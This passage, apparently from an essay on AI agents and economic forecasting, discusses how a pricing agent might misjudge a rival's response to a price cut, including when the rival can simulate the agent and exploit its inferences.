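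The plan is worthwhile if the chance that the rival matches the price cut is below 37%. The agent has no data on this chance, because the rival has never faced a permanent cut. A simplicity prior still favours the shorter theory, that the rival ignores all price cuts, just as it favoured the wrong Phillips curve. If that theory is shorter by 10 bits, the agent puts the chance of a match at about 0.1% and goes ahead.

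The agent could get a better estimate from what it knows about the rival's costs and aims, as economists in Lucas's tradition would. It could also cut the price long enough for the rival to respond, and reverse the cut if the rival matches it. That would cost $850 for each week of matched prices, a modest sum for information the agent cannot get from its records. A planner cannot run this kind of test if its decision is irreversible or its failure would be catastrophic.

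A trial is also less informative if the rival can anticipate how the agent will interpret it. A rival with a copy of the agent can simulate one, two or three weeks of matched prices and find the shortest price war that makes the agent give up. It might match the trial for exactly that long even if a permanent price war would be too expensive. The agent would then wrongly conclude that the rival always matches. To avoid this mistake, the agent would need to consider why the rival matched its prices and what the rival knew about it.

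Lee and colleagues propose building forecasting into general AI agents, which could then estimate competitors' responses before recommending a strategy. The headphone seller left out this step. But the training data they describe come from betting markets, public statistics and news, where the outcomes mostly reflect how people responded to one another. An agent trained on these data could predict well how a competitor responds to an ordinary firm and still be wrong about a competitor that has studied the agent.
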